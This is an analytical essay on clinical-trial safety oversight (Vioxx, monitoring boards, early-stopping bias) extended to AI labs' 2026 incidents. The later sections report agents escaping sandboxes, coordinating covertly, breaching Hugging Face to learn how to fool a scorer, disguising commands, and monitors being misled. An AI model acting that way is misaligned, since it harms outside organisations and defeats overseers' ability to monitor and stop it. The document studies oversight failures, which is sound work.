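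The three omitted cases mattered more for who seemed to be at risk. Eight of the heart attacks on Vioxx were in patients whose medical history called for daily aspirin, a group that accounted for only 4 percent of the time on the drug. The published paper suggested that the danger was confined to this group. All three missing heart attacks were in other patients, and including them changed the count for those patients from 9 on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen to 12 against 4. Neither count is conclusive by itself, but the second is less reassuring for an ordinary patient. The paper also described the overall difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen, which made the less alarming explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, sound established.

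Merck also changed its definitions late in the trial. *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*, published by Kline & Specter, the law firm that questioned her for people suing Merck, covers the list of events that staff sent for classification as possible clots. A version dated 29 December 1999 has 21 kinds of event crossed off, including congestive heart failure. Shapiro, Merck's statistician for VIGOR, testified that her colleagues made the change without knowing the results, because those events had rarely turned out to be clots. Her explanation is plausible, and heart failure is not itself a clot, but whatever the motive, a change made eleven months into a trial is much harder to defend than one made before it starts.

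In 2006 the paper's authors refused the journal's request for a correction. A roughly $21 million review commissioned by Merck's board of directors concluded that management had "acted with integrity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

### The board's ties to Merck

Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, which he disclosed on a form dated 7 February 2000. Eight days later he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx. The contract, which he signed on 6 March, provided for 12 days of work over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000. Some patients in VIGOR were still taking their drugs when he signed.

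NPR reported these ties in June 2006, and *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post, quotes the report at length. Weinblatt replied in writing that he had exercised independent medical judgement throughout and had followed the disclosure rules as best he could. He resented the suggestion that the advisory work conflicted with his role as chair, because the monitoring board "had completed its task." Furberg said the contract could look like a reward for loyalty.

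A second member, David Bjorkman of the University of Utah, first told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the board. He later found in his records that he had given talks for the company in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee also attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence did not stifle discussion.

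None of this proves that money or company pressure changed the votes. Weinblatt pressed Merck for an early analysis when the company wanted to wait, which a chair trying to please Merck would be unlikely to do. CAST's board also waited after an alarming first count, and its sponsor had no commercial stake in the drugs. Misplaced confidence in a treatment may be enough to explain the decision.

Still, the ties did damage even if they didn't influence the votes, because outsiders need to be able to believe that a board's close decision was an honest mistake if it turns out badly. The employee's presence may have mattered more than the stock. Members might hesitate to say that the sponsor's drug was causing heart attacks while someone from the sponsor was taking notes, and nobody reading the minutes later could tell whether they had held anything back.

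### A Merck trial with no monitoring board

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. One trial, protocol 078, enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory problems and compared 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day with placebo. It had no monitoring board. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used company documents to reconstruct what followed. Kronmal had reviewed the documents while working for a plaintiff's lawyer.

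On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the deaths in protocol 078 with those in a finished trial of 692 people who already had Alzheimer's. There were 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo, about three times the risk. The statistician used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group to which the trial first assigned them, even if they stop taking their pills. A count limited to people still taking the drug would miss a patient who felt ill, stopped the drug and died a month later.

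In July, Merck sent the FDA a different count, which for protocol 078 left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. This count had 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Both counts total 46 deaths, but by the usual approximation, 34 against 12 is a difference of 3.2 standard errors, while 29 against 17 is only 1.8. Merck told the FDA that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk. The agency did not receive the intention-to-treat figures until 2003.

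Even the milder count worried the FDA, which asked Merck on 5 December 2001 whether the monitoring board and the ethics board knew about the excess deaths and had commented on the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that there was no monitoring board, and that it had not told the ethics boards because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It described the differences as small and most consistent with chance. The investigators who treated the patients did not know who was taking which pill.

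The ethics boards could hardly have noticed the pattern on their own. Protocol 078 ran at 46 sites, overseen by separate local boards, and by April 2001 it had recorded 30 deaths by the broader count. That averaged less than one death per site, and a single death in a trial of elderly people would not have seemed unusual.

Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, and in 2002 the participants were asked to consent to an extension. Another 20 people on Vioxx died, compared with 12 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. That seems likely, though VIGOR's board had let a trial continue despite a similar imbalance. Unlike VIGOR, Protocol 078 compared Vioxx with placebo, so a board could not have attributed the difference to naproxen. Patients on Vioxx were also being diagnosed with Alzheimer's more often than those on placebo, so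 there was no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

### Why stopping early exaggerates a benefit

A board that sees a treatment working has an ethical reason to stop the trial, since patients in the control group are missing out on the treatment. But early results fluctuate, and a board is most likely to stop when they have fluctuated upward. The results when a trial stops early for benefit therefore tend to overstate that benefit, even if the statistician computed the stopping boundary correctly.

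Suppose a trial with two equal groups stops early for benefit if the difference in heart attacks between them reaches 3 standard errors. To stop after 50 heart attacks, the control group must have had at least 3 × √50, or 21.2, more than the treated group. The closest split that satisfies this is 36 against 14. Since 14 is 61 percent less than 36, every trial that stops at this point will show a risk reduction of at least 61 percent, whatever the treatment's true effect.

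If the treatment actually cuts the risk by 25 percent, about one trial in 45 will reach the threshold by luck and show more than twice the real benefit. The exaggeration shrinks as events accumulate, because a smaller difference can then reach the threshold.

| Events so far | Smallest split that reaches 3 standard errors | Apparent reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 against 14 | 61% |
| 200 | 122 against 78 | 36% |
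| 500 | 284 against 216 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 548 against 452 | 18% |

With a higher early threshold, far fewer trials would stop by chance, but those that did would exaggerate the benefit even more. At 5 standard errors, the smallest split of 50 events that would stop a trial is 43 against 7, an apparent reduction of 84 percent.

An early stop can also be a false alarm about a treatment that does nothing, and the chance of this depends on how common effective treatments are. In the example with 50 events, a useless treatment has a 0.13 percent chance of crossing the threshold, while one that halves the risk has a 26 percent chance. If one in ten treatments halves the risk and the rest do nothing, about 96 percent of the trials that stop have found a real benefit. If only one in a hundred does, the figure falls to 67 percent. Liu and Garrison (2022) had to make a similar assumption, that very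 large effects are rare, when they simulated a million trials to compare apparent benefits with true ones in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*.

### What happened when researchers compared the trials

*The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a 2005 study in which Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. The trials had recruited an average of 63 percent of their planned patients, and 92 of them appeared in leading journals. The median trial had 66 events, and the median reduction in risk was 47 percent. Trials with fewer events had much higher odds of reporting a large effect (an odds ratio of 28). This is roughly to be expected, because with 66 events even a threshold of 2.5 standard errors requires an apparent reduction of about 47 percent.

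The review could not show how much of the benefit was real, because it had nothing to compare the stopped trials with, and some treatments do halve a risk. The same group therefore planned a second study, described in the protocol *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, to compare stopped trials with others on the same question.

In results published in 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that did not, covering 63 questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, a 20 percent reduction in risk in the other trials would typically correspond to a 43 percent reduction in the stopped ones. The gap was largest in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events, and about the same whether or not a trial had a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials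 that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

Statisticians objected that this comparison exaggerates the bias. Trials whose early results are inflated by chance are stopped, so the trials that run to completion have had slightly worse luck than average and understate the benefit. Comparing the two groups adds the two errors together, but pooling all the trials largely cancels them out.

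In the earlier example, suppose 1,000 trials test a treatment that cuts risk by 25 percent. Each has one interim analysis at 50 events and, if it does not stop there, continues to 200. About 22 trials will stop early. The combined risk reduction will be 64 percent in those trials, 24.7 percent in the other 978, and 25 percent in all 1,000. A reviewer who excluded the stopped trials as unreliable would slightly underestimate the treatment's effect.

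The objection is mathematically sound, but it helps only someone who has all the trials. A doctor who reads about a single stopped trial gets an inflated estimate of the treatment's benefit, and that trial may be the only large one. Researchers may also find it hard to justify another trial after a much-publicised success. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* describes the design of a study of whether other researchers keep testing the same question. It also warns that stopping early can leave too little evidence about harms that appear late.

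VIGOR shows why that warning matters. At its interim analysis, 20 patients on Vioxx and 46 on naproxen had had a serious stomach event. The p-value was 0.002, well below the plan's stopping threshold of 0.0059. The trial continued toward its target of 120 events, partly because the FDA wanted more data on the most serious ones. The estimated reduction in stomach events barely changed, from 56 percent to 54 percent, so stopping early would not have exaggerated the benefit. But it would have meant less evidence about heart attacks, and Merck could have announced that the trial had succeeded so clearly that it was unethical to continue.

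### What the FDA recommends on independence

The FDA had no guidance on monitoring boards when VIGOR's board met, and issued its first draft in November 2001. The 2024 draft covers independence in detail, but the FDA's website still listed it as not final in mid-2026, so the 2006 version applies. Even final guidance would only be recommendations, which sponsors can depart from if they meet the underlying regulations.

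Weinblatt signed his advisory contract while patients were still taking the drugs, which would have been hard to reconcile with the draft's advice against continuing financial ties to the sponsor. The FDA gives the same advice about the sponsor's direct competitors, and it also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. Avoiding such appointments could have helped in CAST, where the members shared the general belief that the drugs worked.

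The draft's limits on who may attend closed sessions would have excluded an ordinary Merck employee. The FDA adds that the statistician who presents the figures there should preferably be independent of the sponsor, though it acknowledges that an outsider may know the trial less well. Independent board members may also know less, since the researchers who understand a drug best have often worked with its maker. To address this, the FDA would let the sponsor's staff and investigators share what they know in the open sessions.

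Under these draft recommendations, the sponsor still checks the members for conflicts of interest, including ties to itself. The sponsor also generally decides whether to have a board, so a company could still lawfully run most trials like protocol 078 without one. However, the draft recommends that ethics boards ask whether there is a monitoring board, and who is on it, in trials where serious illness is possible or participants are vulnerable.

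## OpenAI's review bodies and the agent incident of 2026

OpenAI created most of the bodies that review its models, and its managers brief them. Merck had similar control over its own oversight, since it could choose to run a Vioxx trial without a monitoring board. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) left OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests for good.

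### The joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the review process began in 2021 and that the companies had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

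In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. He said some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard this second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Shaw later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

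OpenAI's side of the story is less well documented. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the records and found approval for only one. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, which is a reason for some caution about the account of the approvals.

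The joint board's approval was a rule between two companies, and Microsoft already had a copy of the model, so it could run the test whether or not the board had met. An ethics board similarly can't stop a study that a researcher never submits, but it can rely on federal regulations once it finds out.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. In September 2024 he left the committee and OpenAI made it independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major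 models. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under the agreement with California, it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board.

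On paper, this is more power than a medical monitoring board has, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever used it. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential. Monitoring boards also deliberate in private, but when a large drug trial stops early on a board's advice, the sponsor normally announces the stop and the reason; CAST's result, for example, was on the front page within ten days.

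The power also has a gap because it mainly concerns releases, and a company can train and test a model for months without intending to release it. The model behind most of the 2026 incident was of this kind.

### How the agents got out

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trained and tested them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases had no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in this service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

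Training seems to have encouraged this. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because a file was missing or a tool did not work. Agents that probed their surroundings for another way to finish sometimes succeeded, and the training process rewarded them. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident, it found that such probing had become more common as training went on, as had more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

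The agents' most extreme behavior occurred during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

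Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown flaws and login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. The unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI reports that its customers' data and products were unaffected.

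### Who saw the warnings

OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed timeline, from which it is possible to reconstruct what staff could see at each point.

| Date (2026) | The sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | No halt on record |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call security staff | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
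| 5 July | An outage of the package service, and evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Anyone | OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security staff | Began stopping the tests the same day |

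The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was the best chance to prevent it. The staff on call correctly worked out that agents were using the package service to leave messages and move through the network, but still advised against stopping. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to do some hacking, much as the Rennes team expected their volunteer to come back from hospital.

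On 5 July the company halted some activity, but it treated the problem as compromised software. Responders closed the known flaws and removed the shared credentials, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge did not know the board had existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and again eight days earlier. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet by another route and built a new board.

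OpenAI restarted its tests within two days of finding the compromise, and its published accounts mention no review of that decision by anyone outside the teams involved. The Philadelphia protocol at least required outside agreement before dosing could resume. A halt on 27 June might not have been enough either, if the tests had restarted as quickly.

In July, according to OpenAI's timeline, a security alert drew attention to the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it with Hugging Face only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the event. Some later accounts make the discovery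 sound more orderly than it was. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit, although the July event in OpenAI's timeline was the alert, not a scheduled audit.

The detection lag depends on what counts as recognition. The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the sighting in late May. If the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run on 27 June, someone able to act had recognised at least part of the problem after 32 days, and a bad decision caused the remaining 22 days of delay. OpenAI writes that the staff "advised", which suggests that the decision was someone else's, but it does not say whose.

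OpenAI published two assessments of the incident on 26 August. In its technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should" instead of "could", and in it OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. The timeline better supports the second wording.

The agents also wrote out a large amount of reasoning that nobody was reading, and many were explicit about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI already had software that monitored such reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right for this incident,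 but OpenAI had tuned those monitors using what the investigation found, so they would probably be slower to catch something unfamiliar. A page also only helps if the person who receives it stops the run, which did not happen on 27 June.

### When the work stopped and what restarted

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Starting at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. If OpenAI's responders had met the targets it later set, 30 minutes for the alert and 30 more for the response, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents reached the secrets. A delay of a few hours seldom matters much in a drug trial, but agents can do a great deal of damage in that time.

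OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and told the public what had happened the next day. Confirming that the model was no longer running took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. Halting a model is harder than locking up a drug in a hospital pharmacy, because a company may have many copies of the model in use and needs a reliable list of them to stop them all.

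By 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under tighter controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades. OpenAI now requires the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all training and tests that involve tools. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold as part of a wider pause. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The need for such rules suggests that responsibility had been unclear in June and July.

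The new rule for severe alerts would have helped on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, and on-call staff had established that the alert was genuine. People can also disregard such a rule, as the Philadelphia team did, and OpenAI is building a system that would end tests automatically if nobody responds.

### What is not known about the committee's role

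OpenAI's accounts of the incident mention the Safety and Security Committee only briefly. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new restrictions in its research systems, and that the committee had oversight of the review. A spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026) three days later that the committee had oversight. The closing lines of the technical report add that the investigation and the remedies went through the company's established review processes, and name the committee and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

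None of these accounts gives the date when the committee first heard of the problem. It is therefore unknown whether anyone told its members about the May sighting, the June alert or the July outage before the agents reached Hugging Face, or whether they had any say in restarting the tests on 7 July. The record attributes the decisions to stop work in late July to responders or to "OpenAI", with teams reporting to executive leadership. The committee may have demanded some of these decisions, or may have heard about them afterwards.

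The committee most likely learned of the incident at about the same time as senior management. If the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board on 5 July, outside directors who rely on management for briefings are very unlikely to have known either. This is an inference, and minutes could disprove it. But the ethics boards in Philadelphia also relied on the people they oversaw for information.

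The power to delay a release would not have helped much, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model. A committee would need to hear about dangerous behaviour during training and be able to halt a test. In its published descriptions, OpenAI gives the committee general oversight of safety and security practices, which might extend that far, but does not explain how the committee would order a halt.

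In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that outside evaluators working inside a company take serious or unresolved concerns to a body like this committee. This would give the committee a source of information other than the managers it oversees.

OpenAI has changed the staff structure beneath these bodies. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August and reassigned its work on catastrophic risks to other groups. Spreading the work could involve more people, but it could also make it harder to tell who should have noticed a warning, which was already a problem in June.

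### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and discusses, at unusual length, how those findings could be wrong.

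They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became the coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gathered information for the rest by running experiments that risked making them fail their own task. OpenAI's account describes a few that refused to take part and some that objected to particular tactics.

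METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The common explanation, which OpenAI gave in its first statement, was that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer for any task, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

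This matters for oversight because the agents were trying to mislead something meant to check on them. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR estimates that agents disguised commands they were running in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless OpenAI means that the logs were intact but some of the commands in them were misleading. METR could not rule out more successful tampering, since a perfect forgery would leave no trace.

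The investigation was much narrower than an inquiry into a failed drug trial would be. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. The French inspectors in Rennes reconstructed who had telephoned whom and when, but the company's own account is the only source on equivalent questions at OpenAI, such as why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

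The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had taken out of use, and they depended on staff to retrieve data from the company's systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

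METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Monitoring boards face the same pressure, since their members may hope for further work from a sponsor. The report is still the best independent evidence available on the agents' behaviour. The investigators found errors in OpenAI's first account, and OpenAI gave them more data each time they came back.

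### A failure of the models or of the company

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 independent experts. The panel's first brief, released on 21 September 2026, was about the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for it: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio argued that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment.

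The panel's main conclusion was that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents, which may understand the safeguards and plan around them. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The conclusion seems right, and the case for it is stronger than it appears in the press release, because Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion there and OpenAI recognised its part only afterwards.

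Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary company liability. Much of the timeline supports them. OpenAI gave agents a shared service that they could use to reach each other, left its monitors off and let a run continue after its own staff had traced the problem. It could have avoided each of these mistakes without any advance in AI research.

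But the criticism is partly unfair to the panel, which did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. Better management also would not have removed the behaviour OpenAI found in its training records, where agents earned rewards for getting around obstacles. The two explanations require different overseers. A security auditor could have found the weak points in the sandbox, but only someone studying the training runs could have seen that the agents were becoming more inclined to look for them.

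Public authorities have also started to ask about liability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. A subpoena could produce the internal messages from May and June that METR's investigation did not cover.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

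OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day after seeing suspicious transcripts. By the next day they had identified three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

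Six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. In each, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the connection open. In four, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

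The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, but no one read it until another company's incident prompted Anthropic to look. Once it looked, it halted its tests within a day. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had seen warnings and did not act on them.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found it in a group of runs that the search had left out. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the screening flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

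The result is reassuring, but finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A method that catches 80 percent of such incidents would find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). The reviewer was also a model from the same company as the models under review, as in the OpenAI investigation.

Anthropic changed its mind about the causes as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they were given. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic had also described it as encouraging in July that an unreleased research model stopped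 its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns that model continued. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

That bias can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to treat them as true. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and may interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

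## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. In March 2026, for example, METR sent an employee into Anthropic to test its defences, before anyone knew of an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer began after such break-ins. Embedded evaluators may notice warnings that the company's own staff have missed or played down if the company lets them see enough, but this helps only if someone acts on what they find.

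### Three weeks at Anthropic

A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one weakness within 24 hours of METR identifying it. METR thought another would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

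Most outside evaluators have tested models over the internet, which lets them see how a model answers but not how the company monitors it. The pilot showed that a skilled outsider can learn enough about a company's monitoring in three weeks to find faults its builders had missed. Anthropic's system was probably not unusual in having such faults. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's equivalent system and also found several new weaknesses.

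An evaluator who finds several faults still does not know how many remain. A second evaluator, working separately, would make a rough estimate possible. If each found eight faults and four were the same, the second would have found half of the first one's eight. This suggests that each finds about half of the faults, and that there are about 16 in total. The estimate would probably be too low, because both evaluators would tend to find the easier faults.

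The pilot covered only part of the monitoring. METR's account does not mention testing what happened after an alert, the stage at which OpenAI's response failed on 27 June.

When METR visited, Anthropic's files also contained a record of the January break-in, which the company did not find until August. METR was testing the monitoring, not searching old records, so it had no reason to come across the incident. But anyone who took the visit as a general check on Anthropic's safety would have been wrongly reassured.

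Anthropic had also chosen to invite METR. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to arrange one-off reviews when they expect good results. METR and Anthropic had only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's report describes no procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix the weaknesses.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews Anthropic's written case that its models are safe enough. It published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, some covering a single section of a report. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that a model would take harmful actions on its own initiative and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the same would hold for future models within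 certain limits. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the redactions mattered.

These reviews resemble an ethics board's yearly review because the reviewer works largely from what the developer has written. A careful reviewer can find a gap in the argument but can't easily tell whether a monitoring system works as described.

The reviews also take time. METR published its review of part of the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The public waited between about seven weeks and three months for these reviews, though Anthropic may have heard the criticisms sooner. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so the slowest reviews could appear when the next report is nearly due.

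### A design for continuous access

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Any part of the company's work that affects safety | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend |
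| How do they get information? | From systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is finished, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the company chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
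| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Anyone from the staff involved to a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

In this design, assessing a company's monitoring includes checking whether someone reviews each alert in time to prevent harm. Charnock and colleagues also show why outsiders should check a company's own figures. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but it was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Such a figure can be accurate for one kind of activity but irrelevant to another, and someone with access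 to the systems could find out what it omits.

Evaluators would also test checkpoints during training, because the final model may no longer show warning signs that were plain earlier. In one phase of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. A model may later learn to leave such reasoning out of its written thoughts, or to phrase it innocently, while its behaviour stays the same.

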